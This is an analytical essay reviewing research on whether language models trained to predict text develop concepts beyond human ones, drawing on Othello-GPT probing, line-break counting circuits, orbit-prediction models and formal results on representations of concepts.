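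Selection works even when people share misconceptions, provided that those who know a subject write about it more than others do. Take a lawyer who is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor with the opposite record. Each is right 60% of the time on an even mix of questions. If each writes equally about both subjects, a model that reproduces their answers at a temperature of 1 is also right 60% of the time. If instead the lawyer writes 80% of the text on law and the doctor 80% of the text on medicine, the same model is right

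> 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

or 78% of the time. It beats both of them without any change of temperature, simply because it predicts what people usually write on each subject. In the experiments with fictional facts, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly to what they knew.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) offers some support from real chess. It combines several models, each trained further on one grandmaster's games, with a component that chooses which model to use. This system played better than an otherwise identical one whose models had trained on shuffled mixtures of players, so keeping the grandmasters separate evidently preserved something useful.

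Selection depends on identifying the experts, which is harder when everyone performs poorly. Similarly, a model trained only on text by people who share a weakness has little evidence from which to detect it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tests a method that estimates the expertise of the people or programs demonstrating a task. On a scale from 0 to 1, its errors stayed below 0.004 when expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When every demonstrator was between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to about 0.1 on most tasks, as large as the values it was estimating, and the method tended to rate poor demonstrations too highly. A second stage of training largely corrected this.

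The third way is to combine facts that no single person has put together. If one writer knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born, a model trained on both might be able to link the film to the director's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues found this much harder for their model, which answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. It reached over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step, because it then only had to retrieve two facts in turn, each of which some expert knew.

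Language models can therefore exceed any one person they imitate in knowledge and ability, but none of these mechanisms needs a concept that all people lack. Averaging finds a move that many players already find some of the time, selection finds an answer that some expert already knows, and the combined facts use the same people, places and relations as the separate ones. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", where a model would find a skill that none of its sources has. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. By contrast, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) says that such averaging models combine players' strengths into "novel, superior strategies", but the chess results show only stronger play, which averaging can explain.

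Tang and colleagues cite research showing that AlphaZero, the program on which Leela is based, encodes chess knowledge that humans lacked but can learn. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself to win, so a useful idea improved its results whether or not any human had thought of it. When a model learns to predict human moves, the same idea lowers its loss only if it helps predict what people will do.

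Some chess positions may confuse people for reasons that no coach has described, and a network trained to predict blunders would predict better if it detected them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained such a network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and it clearly outperformed simpler methods. Its accuracy alone can't show whether it detects undescribed reasons or relies on the warning signs that coaches already teach.

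## Recovering the causes behind what a text reports

Some of what people write down depends on things that no writer controls, unlike a chess move, which the player chooses. The sample determines the melting point a chemist reports, a football match determines the score in a news report, and a program's code determines what appears in its log. The anchoring view has the least support in text like this, where people did not decide what the key tokens would be. If something the writers don't understand affects what they report, a model that tracks it may predict their reports better than one that tracks only what the writers know.

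### Notes on an unrecognised disease

AGI Friday illustrates this with an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new, poorly understood disease. One note begins with a bat farmer who has a cough, and a model has to predict that he then "spikes a fever", which the doctors only had to record. A weak model might guess correctly because "cough" and "fever" often appear together. AGI Friday argues that a model that keeps improving will eventually need a theory of the disease, which could also be used to predict what will happen to new patients and which medicine will help them.

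Whether prediction requires a theory depends on whether a simpler rule predicts equally well. Suppose half of the patients with a cough have the new disease and half have bronchitis. Fever follows in 90% of cases of the new disease and 30% of cases of bronchitis. Identifying each patient's illness lowers a model's average loss in predicting fever from 0.97 bits to 0.68. But if everyone with the new disease farms bats and nobody with bronchitis does, a model can reach the same loss by giving fever a probability of 90% for bat farmers and 30% for everyone else. A variable for the disease would not improve its predictions.

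The rule fails once the disease spreads to people who have never touched a bat. It gives their fevers a probability of 30% when the true figure is 90%, so its average loss is 1.6 bits instead of 0.47. Training corrects this only if the training text includes such patients.

Tracking a hidden cause becomes more useful when many clues point to it and many later events depend on it. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no clues to whether a patient has a new disease, and twenty later events that may or may not happen. A table with a separate probability for every event after every combination of clues needs 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 entries. If the clues and events are related only through the disease, a model can estimate the chance of disease from the clues and use that to predict each event. This model needs 61 numbers, one for how common the disease is and two for each clue and each event. With unlimited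 data, the table would predict each event as well as the model does. In practice, most of the table's entries would rest on too few patients.

A network might do something in between, such as adding up the clues to get a score. That score would effectively be an estimate of whether the patient has the disease, even if nobody had named the disease yet.

This is the clearest case so far in which prediction could reward a concept that people lack. If doctors write "pneumonia" for both the new disease and several old ones, a model that separates them has a finer category. As with *flu*, the model would also have to track severity if doctors used the word only for severe cases. The disease also has to leave traces in the notes, and doctors tend to record what they already think is important. Someone who read all the notes might also find the pattern, as epidemiologists often do.

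Predicting which medicine will help is harder than predicting what the notes will report. Suppose severe and mild cases are equally common, and doctors mostly give a drug to the severe ones:

| Patients | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug | Share given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Mild | 80% | 90% | 20% |

The drug helps both groups, but only 50% of the patients who take it recover, compared with 70% of those who don't. A model that cannot tell how ill each patient is will predict the notes best by expecting worse outcomes after the drug. Log loss rewards the model for inferring severity from other clues in the notes, and if it does so, it can also detect the drug's benefit. If the notes contain no such clues, even the best possible predictor of the notes would be a poor basis for choosing treatments.

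### The board behind a list of moves

Nobody has a full list of the hidden causes behind medical notes, so it is hard to check whether a model has found them. Board games avoid this problem. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the colours.

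In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million records of random legal Othello games. They did not give it the rules, and its 60 tokens for the squares carried no information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, and its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorising whole games cannot explain the result.

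Tracking the board lowers the loss a great deal here. Suppose a board has 40 empty squares, 10 of which are legal moves and equally likely to come next. A model that predicts from the empty squares alone has a loss of log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, and one that also identifies the legal moves has a loss of 3.3 bits. This 2-bit difference is nearly a hundred times the reduction in loss from the virus refinement each time the forum writers chose between *cold* and *flu*.

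To see whether Othello-GPT tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might be computing the board state rather than reading it from the model.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. The probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white.

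The rules explain why these labels suit the model. A move is legal if it traps the other player's discs, whichever colour they are, so one set of calculations works for both players. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the label with whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" | black | white |
| "Yours" | white | black |

A linear probe adds up separate contributions from each variable. No such sum can produce this table, because changing whose turn it is reverses what "mine" means.

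Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white, or the other way round, so the two descriptions make the same distinctions and neither is finer. Players use both. More importantly, the first linear probes missed information that was easy to read once researchers looked for a slightly different variable, and they would be even more likely to miss a variable further from human categories.

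Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the model by adding the probe's direction to its activity. After the edit, the model's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.7 without the edit. Li and colleagues had shown earlier that a more complicated edit works even for boards that no legal game could produce.

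A probe could also read which discs the latest move had flipped. A person following the game uses these flips to update the board one move at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't carry out 60 updates in sequence and must instead work out each position from the whole list of moves. In the second half of the game, it often identified the legal moves before the layer where the complete board first appeared. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the model may use simpler clues that don't require the whole board.

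Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned highly similar board features. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, although there are few ways to summarize an Othello game other than by the state of the board.

A list of moves may also fit more than one board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains models on several versions of the game, and some lists are legal under two sets of rules that flip different discs. The best prediction then weights the legal moves on each board by the probability that the game follows that board's rules. Editing the model's representation of the board under another version's rules changed its predictions for standard Othello about as effectively as editing its representation of the standard board. This suggests that the model largely reuses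 one representation for several versions.

### Does the model have a board or a collection of rules?

A model can represent the board accurately and still compute it piecemeal. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that earlier researchers had found to follow a local rule. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule doesn't check the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong and other neurons must correct it.

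Singh and colleagues looked for more neurons of this kind by fitting each neuron with a decision tree that reaches an answer after at most four questions about the board. In layer 5, which helps identify legal moves, such trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Replacing well-fitted neurons with their trees preserved most of the model's accuracy, but removing the neurons greatly reduced it.

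The researchers then switched off the neurons that detect one pattern that makes a move legal. When that pattern made the move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but in most cases the model could still find the move without them. Singh and colleagues cite other research on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules.

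None of this conflicts with the probe results. Thousands of overlapping local rules can produce the correct board, and edits to that board change the predictions. It is less clear whether the model can use the board for other tasks.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training models on new tasks. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each Othello board and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled lists of moves. If the model organises games by board, it should give the same answer for different lists that lead to the same board. A pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 on this, where 1 is perfect, and a transformer without pre-training scored 0.71. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the one without pre-training.

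Vafa and colleagues think that models group together boards that have the same legal moves. When they trained a model to write out the board, the board it wrote was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the actual one. These groups are coarser than the actual board, but they could be enough to score well in training. Only the legal moves matter for predicting the next token, and the model can reread all the earlier moves before predicting the token after that.

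Other results in the same paper are more favourable. Transformers fine-tuned to judge whether black or white had more discs were right 96% of the time with pre-training and 75% without. Counting discs requires knowing more than the legal moves, so pre-training must have taught the model something else about the board. The two results suggest that the model has much of the relevant information but does not automatically rely on it when it learns an arbitrary rule from 100 examples.

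In a simpler experiment, a walker on a row of five positions steps left, steps right or stays put at random, but can't step past either end. In the three middle positions, all three moves are equally likely, so a model can predict the next move as well as possible without knowing which of those positions the walker is in. It still has to keep track of the steps somehow to tell when the walker has reached an end.

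Every model that Vafa and colleagues trained made legal top predictions 100% of the time. When they repeated the random-label test, the transformer scored 0.48 on how consistently it treated the same position. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78. A network's design therefore affects which variables it learns, even when the data and the prediction score are the same.

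In a 2024 study, Vafa and other colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale with real maps. Models that predicted routes accurately had incoherent street maps. If two junctions allow the same turns, confusing them may not affect the next prediction, even though the routes that follow lead to different places. Such a map is a faulty version of the human one, so it doesn't support the claim that prediction leads to finer concepts.

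### Counting towards the end of a line

Some text, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, keeps each line within a fixed number of characters. The writer chooses the words, but the line width determines where each line ends. People can see how much room is left on a line, while a language model receives only a list of tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts these line breaks.

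In one of their examples, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. This prediction requires the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the predicted next word.

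The model's average activity for each count lies on a curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation along it. Seen in three of these dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. Nearby counts have similar positions on it, while counts that are far apart are easy to distinguish. Astral Codex Ten describes this solution as a compromise. Representing the count as a position along a straight line would put neighbouring counts very close together or make the largest values enormous, while using a separate dimension for every count from 1 to 150 would use up a lot of the model's capacity. The width of the line has a similar curve, which the model computes at each line break.

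Next, the model compares the two curves. A simplified version with circles shows how. Place a count of i characters at angle c·i on a circle, and a width of k at angle c·k, where c is a constant. The similarity between the two points is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(c(k − i)), which is highest when the line is exactly full. Rotating the count forward by c·5 changes the similarity to

> cos(c(k − i − 5))

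which is highest when five characters remain. This works for any width. In Claude, some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate one token to others, rotate the curves in much this way. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between a count and a width was never more than about 0.25. Afterwards it was close to 1 for pairs with the right gap.

A single head leaves some ambiguity. One head the researchers examined gave similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remained. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different rotations, so that each head distinguishes cases for which another gives similar outputs.

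Finally, the model has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions. On a graph with one quantity on each axis, a straight diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't. A similar boundary, calculated from average activity, ranked a real line break above another token about 91% of the time.

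Experiments confirmed that the model uses these quantities. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count greatly worsened predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Replacing the activity for one count with the activity for another changed whether the model broke the line after "also called". Gurnee and colleagues found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

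All the main variables here are familiar. For example, typewriters signalled how much space remained on a line by ringing a bell when the carriage came near the end. The model encodes these variables in an unfamiliar way, but that does not imply that the concepts themselves are unfamiliar. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar comparison with brain cells that track a person's location. Researchers describe the activity of these cells with high-dimensional doughnut shapes, which nobody notices while walking around.

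The way the researchers found the mechanism is more encouraging for anyone looking for unknown variables. Their first attempts with probes made little progress because, as they later realised, they were looking for quantities the model did not represent cleanly, such as a combination of position and line width. They succeeded with a method that splits a model's activity into many features without being told what to look for, and then by checking when each feature was active. Even so, they could map the curves only because they recognised what the features were counting, and they expect this to be much harder for complex concepts.

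Further training of the assistant is unlikely to explain the ability, because even very small models can predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues note that predicting line breaks was one of the 400 largest groups of predictions that Michaud and colleagues found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia base model. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) looks for a similar curve in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and suggests that training the model towards a helix could improve its counting and line breaks.

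Gurnee and colleagues also mention a variable that few writers would think about, the width of each line in pixels. If the original document used a font with letters of different widths, a model could predict line breaks better by estimating this width. They did not test whether any model does this, and typesetters already have the concept.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Newton's law of gravity provides a more demanding test of whether prediction leads a model to underlying causes. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This description can predict where a planet will be, but it does not say why. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

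> F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The same law also explains the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the planets' positions written as tokens. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the correct forces for 1% of the positions, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

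In a larger version of the test, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of which was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law every time.

The planet's mass could confound the test, because it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit and a model cannot infer it from positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two correct force values from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance varied within a given system. They also tried pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range, and the model again failed to recover the law.

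These failures are less surprising given what the score rewards. Once a model has seen enough of an orbit, it can work out the ellipse and how fast the planet moves along it, and these determine every later position. The force adds no information about the next token, so learning it would not lower the loss.

In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without saying that those 10 values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. A model may therefore learn a concept from text but fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

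Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to repair the orbit model and found that part of the problem was how it represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the network had no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Even after training, a linear readout of the coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four blurred clouds. A model that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances accurately, and so can't calculate the force.

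Liu and colleagues instead gave the model ordinary coordinates, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many earlier positions the model received. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions less well (about 0.9).

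Newton's method explains the change. Over a short time step,

> next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Gravity determines the acceleration, so a model that can calculate it needs only two positions. Tracing an ellipse takes more than two points, though a hundred are plenty.

The repair therefore worked by withholding most of the context from the model. Models with more context had lower prediction errors, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than calculating one step at a time. In this experiment, the best predictor used Kepler's concepts and a worse one used Newton's. Liu and colleagues also made the task easier by giving every sun the same mass, and they trained on squared distance instead of log loss. Their results show that a transformer can represent forces, but give no reason to think that next-token prediction would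 favour them.

Ellipses and forces are both standard physics, so neither model went beyond human concepts. The original model's odd formulas are not evidence of a finer concept either, since they changed from one sample to the next. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the underlying law to handle cases very unlike its training data. Training could reward learning the law if the data included many such cases, for example planets that leave their ellipses when they pass close to a second star. A large collection of text covers far more kinds of situation than simulated orbits do, so training on it rewards learning general causes more than training on the orbits did.

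### Facts that no single author put together

Pooling many texts can reveal a cause that none of them states. In a 2024 study by Treutlein and colleagues, language models inferred the identity of an unnamed city from distances scattered across their training data. Vafa and colleagues cite this as evidence that models can infer knowledge from separate pieces of training data and use it in other tasks. For example, a place 344 km from London and 878 km from Berlin is either Paris or a spot in the North Sea. Once a model has identified the place as Paris, it can predict the city's distance from Madrid or the language its residents speak. One hidden variable then accounts for many separate facts, though here that variable is a city people already know.

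In the example of the drug for the new disease, the knowledge itself would be new. Suppose that 60% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it, and that each doctor gives it to ten patients chosen at random and withholds it from ten others. Chance typically shifts the difference that one doctor sees by about 22 percentage points, which easily hides a benefit of 10. Pooling the results of a thousand such doctors reduces that shift to about 0.7 points.

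A model trained on all their notes would have strong evidence that the drug works, even though no doctor did. But using this evidence would lower its loss by only about 0.007 bits each time a note reported the outcome. The discovery would also be a new fact about a drug and recovery, and the doctors already had concepts for both.

The same distinction matters when researchers ask models to forecast scientific results. Luo and colleagues (2024) compared models' forecasts of neuroscience results with those of experts, and Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) used word statistics to make predictions about materials. A model can do well at such tasks by combining hints from more papers than any scientist could read. For example, a material whose name appears among the same words as the names of good conductors may be worth testing as a conductor. This would be a real prediction about an untested material,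 but it would use the human category "conductor".

Showing that a model had found a new category would take a different kind of test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a discovery and then look inside it for the concept that scientists introduced later. Hepatitis C would be a good candidate. Researchers identified the virus in 1989, but it had long been infecting people, often through blood transfusions, and many infections became chronic, so case notes from earlier decades may contain traces of it.

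A team could train a model on medical text from before 1970, then give it notes on hepatitis patients whose stored blood was later tested for a virus unknown to their doctors. Suppose a probe trained on some of these patients could tell which of the others had the virus, and did so better than a probe that used only the diagnoses and symptoms in the notes. The model would then probably have picked up a distinction that the doctors had not made. Changing the activity that the probe reads should also change the model's predictions about which patients would stay ill. The researchers would have to keep all later documents out of the training text, since even a modern archivist's comment could reveal the answer. But they would not have to guess which variable to look for, as they usually would, because the virus is now known.

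## What may keep a text predictor near human concepts

The hepatitis test would fail if doctors' notes from before 1970 contained no trace of the virus. One of four arguments for the anchoring view is that text may lack such traces. The others are that people's words follow their concepts, that much of a model's ability may come from copying human reasoning, and that text can't contain discoveries nobody has made. These arguments depend on different facts, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

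### Text leaves out much of what caused it

People often say that a language model learns the probability of the next word. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, separates three distributions that this could mean:

- the full distribution, which gives the probability of the next token given the text so far and the writer's actual circumstances, such as the facts of the matter and what the writer believes and wants
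- the text-only distribution, which gives the probability of the next token for someone who sees only the text
- the model's distribution, which is what a trained network computes

The text-only distribution averages the full one over every set of circumstances z, weighted by how probable the text makes it:

> p(next token | text) = sum over z of p(next token | text, z) × p(z | text)

More data and larger networks can bring the model's distribution closer to the text-only one, but they can't close the remaining gap to the full distribution unless the text contains everything about the circumstances that helps predict the next token.

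Corielli illustrates the gap with two processes that print digits. One alternates 0 and 1, and the other tosses a fair coin for each digit. His version can switch between the two, but suppose that a single process produces the whole run and that both are equally common. After 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the alternating process is 16 times as likely as the coin, so an ideal predictor gives the next digit a 97% chance of being 1. If the coin is in fact producing the digits, the predictor's distribution has 0.19 bits of entropy, while the true distribution has 1 bit, and the predictor's expected loss on the next digit is 2.6 bits. The predictor has made no mistake, since the alternating process produces 16 out of 17 such runs. Raising the temperature would make it less confident but no better at identifying the process.

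Evidence from outside the text, such as a laboratory test or a database lookup, can help. Corielli shows that a report contradicting the predictor's favoured explanation overturns it only if the report's reliability is higher than the probability the predictor gave that explanation. Here the predictor gives the alternating process a probability of 94%. If a source that is right 90% of the time reports "coin", that probability falls only to 64%, but if the source is right 99% of the time, it falls to 14%. The predictor must also have learned what such reports mean.

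This supports the anchoring view less than it seems to, because Corielli's ideal predictor has a category for each process even though it can't determine which one it is observing. Similarly, a model might have the concept of a particular virus but be unable to determine whether the writer of a forum post is infected with it.

Text may also lack the information needed to identify a finer category. Suppose a disease has two equally common strains that nobody has told apart, one causing fever in 90% of patients and the other in 10%. If each document reports only whether one patient had a fever, half will report a fever, just as they would if there were a single strain with a 50% rate, so no number of such documents could reveal the strains. If each document instead covers two people in a household who share a strain, both or neither will have a fever in 82% of documents, compared with 50% if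 there were one strain. With three people per household, an ideal learner that assumed two strains could work out both fever rates and how common each strain is, even though no document mentions strains.

The best reply to the argument from omission is that many reports about the same thing can together reveal what none of them states, as distances from several cities revealed that an unnamed city was Paris. This works only if a reader can tell which reports are about the same thing. If someone scattered the household records and removed the names, the reader could no longer find the pattern.

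Text records some subjects better than others. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) expects models that learn about the world from text to be stronger on abstract relations and causes, and weaker on exact quantities and perception. On that view, a text predictor would be more likely to develop finer-than-human concepts for contracts than for smells.

Text also leaves out what people mean, which creates a difficulty for the anchoring view itself. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M, given only the utterance U, into two parts:

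> H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

C is the context that speaker and listener share. The first term is the doubt that remains when the listener has the context, and the second is the doubt that the context would remove. Cheng and Cotterell prove that their sum limits how often anyone can recover the meaning from any representation of the utterance, even one produced by a perfect learner with unlimited data.

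One test of the ceiling used 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can infer it, as in "have chewing gum?" for "do you have chewing gum?", and about a fifth of the lines dropped one. A simple rule, which used the pronoun when it was present and guessed "I" otherwise, was right 85% of the time. The ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. Decoders that used the internal activity of six open models, three of them trained on images as well as text, did little better than the simple rule. A second test used descriptions people had given of one of three colour chips to a partner who could see all three. The ceiling on recovering the colour to within a set distance from the descriptions alone was 70%, and every model scored below it.

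Those ceilings apply to an utterance read on its own. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model usually has some of that conversation. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, and they expect leading models to get closer to the ceilings. Still, if text leaves out much of what people mean, a text predictor could miss human concepts for the same reason it misses finer ones.

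### Human words depend on human concepts

People use their own concepts to choose the words that a model has to predict, so tracking those concepts lowers its loss, as tracking severity did in the forum example.

In this way, a model could learn mainly how human concepts relate to one another. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the philosopher Stevan Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner could discover which words are similar and how they combine without learning what any of them refers to. The paper also cites research that describes a language model as approximating a whole community's model of the world. If so, a model could contain much more knowledge than any individual has and still use concepts that the community shares.

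Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give this argument its most formal version. They assume that human-interpretable concepts generate text. Let c be one complete combination of settings, such as "severe illness, worried writer, past tense". Then

> p(context, next token) = sum over c of p(c) × p(context | c) × p(next token | c)

Their theorem concerns the list of numbers that a network computes from the context and passes to its output layer. Under certain conditions,

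> representation of the context ≈ A × [log p(c₁ | context), log p(c₂ | context), …] + b

where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context. Suppose severity is the only concept. As the context raises the probability of severe illness from 50% to 90% and then 99%, the log odds go from 0 to 3.2 to 6.6 bits. The theorem predicts that the representation will move along a straight line, and about twice as far for 99% as for 90%. A linear probe could therefore read severity from it.

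The conditions are:

- The concepts are discrete and finite in number, and once they are fixed, the context gives no further help in predicting the next token.
- The network has enough data and capacity, and trains well enough, for its predictions to equal the true probabilities.
- There is a set of tokens whose output weights differ enough from one another to cover every dimension of the representation.
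- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- Swapping one token in that set for another barely changes the probability of each combination of concepts.
- When the context is also known, the same swap changes the log-probability of each combination by an amount that shrinks towards zero.

If the context and next token fully determine the concepts, the formula is exact. Otherwise it has an error term, which approaches zero as the remaining uncertainty about the concepts does.

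Liu and colleagues call their conditions mild, but some are demanding. The concepts must include everything in the context that affects the next token, even that the writer has just typed "Elvis Pres". The condition on swapping tokens also rules out some of the most informative words. In the forum example, writers who say *flu* are severely ill 90% of the time and those who say *cold* 10% of the time, so swapping the two words changes the probabilities greatly.

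Even if every condition holds, the concepts' probabilities may not be recoverable from the representation. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and the linear transformation A turns a million log-probabilities into a few thousand numbers, so many sets of probabilities could produce the same representation. A conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls A invertible, while the abstract of the full paper calls it only linear.

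More importantly for the anchoring view, the proof does not require the concepts to be human. Liu and colleagues call whatever variables generate the text "human-interpretable concepts". The theorem would still hold if c stood for viruses, or for categories that no person has, as long as those variables met the same conditions. It supports the claim that a good predictor represents whatever generated its training text. Liu and colleagues assume that human concepts generated the text, which is the point in dispute.

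Liu and colleagues took 27 pairs of inputs, each pair differing in one yes-or-no concept, and computed the difference in representation within each pair. They also trained a linear classifier for each concept. In Pythia and Llama 2 models, each classifier aligned much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with the others. Some of this agreement was to be expected because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs. The test also couldn't detect any concepts beyond the 27 human ones it started with.

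Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) study this question without assuming its answer in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They start with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context, with a 1 wherever the word follows that context in the training text and a 0 elsewhere. They subtract each column's average, then apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into independent patterns and ranks them by strength. In a simplified model of training, the network learns these patterns strongest first, and its representations of words and contexts come to reflect them.

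A small example shows what the patterns can look like. Take the words *dog*, *trout*, *tulip* and *fern*. One context allows both animals, another allows both plants, and four more allow one word each. The decomposition gives three patterns:

| Strength | dog | trout | tulip | fern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | + | + | − | − |
| 1 | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | + | − |

The strongest of the three patterns separates animals from plants, and the two weaker ones make finer distinctions. Because the weaker two are equally strong, the data don't determine them individually. They could be replaced by one pattern that separates *dog* and *tulip* from *trout* and *fern*, and another that separates *dog* and *fern* from *trout* and *tulip*. No human category groups dogs with tulips, but a model with these two patterns and the strongest one could still identify every word and tell whether it names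 an animal.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis give a similar example. Their second pattern separates warm-blooded animals from aquatic ones and, among plants, the trait of growing roots from that of reproducing by pollen. They say that people can't interpret every pattern, and that familiar categories appear when several patterns are combined. One pattern picks out animals, adding another narrows this to mammals, and adding one more narrows it to cats.

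This theory is the best reply to the argument from human words. Predicting those words rewards a model for being able to compute human categories, but it may compute them from unfamiliar variables, and the mathematics doesn't make its distinctions stop where human ones do. The theory is highly simplified, though. It assumes the network can give each context any representation, its result about learning order uses squared error instead of log loss, and the finest category in its example is "feline", which people already have.

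Real models may also fall short of the human concepts in their training text. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) builds on studies in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. Language models relied on verbal associations much more than people did, and larger models didn't seem to do better. Relying too heavily on associated words makes a concept different from the human one without making it finer. The models' internal activity sometimes matched people more closely than the models' answers did, so some of the gap may come from how the models use what they represent.

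### Copying how people reason

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky raises the question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. We can't settle this from log loss alone. A model that works out who will win an election so that it can predict tomorrow's headline is thinking in order to predict. A model that predicts, sentence by sentence, how an analyst would reason about the election, and arrives at a winner that way, is thinking by predicting.

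Christiano suggests a test using news stories. A model can predict the outcome of a story directly, or it can predict a person thinking step by step about what will happen next. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people have written down. Those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people.

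He thought each method was better in some ways. Models have a great deal of tacit knowledge that people lack about news stories, and this helps them predict directly. But he considered imitating human steps the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant tasks. Abreu and colleagues' experiment with invented facts fits this view, since their model answered far more two-step questions correctly when it could write out the intermediate fact.

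The test is confounded because writing out steps gives a model more computation before it answers. A fairer version would let the direct method produce the same number of tokens with no reasoning in them. If written reasoning still gave better forecasts, the content of the human steps would be helping.

Copying written human reasoning keeps a model near human concepts because the steps are in human words. If a doctor's reasoning goes from symptoms to *flu* and from *flu* to advice, a model that copies it has to go through *flu* too, even if it has finer information about the virus internally. However, the internal variables the model uses to predict each word don't have to match the words.

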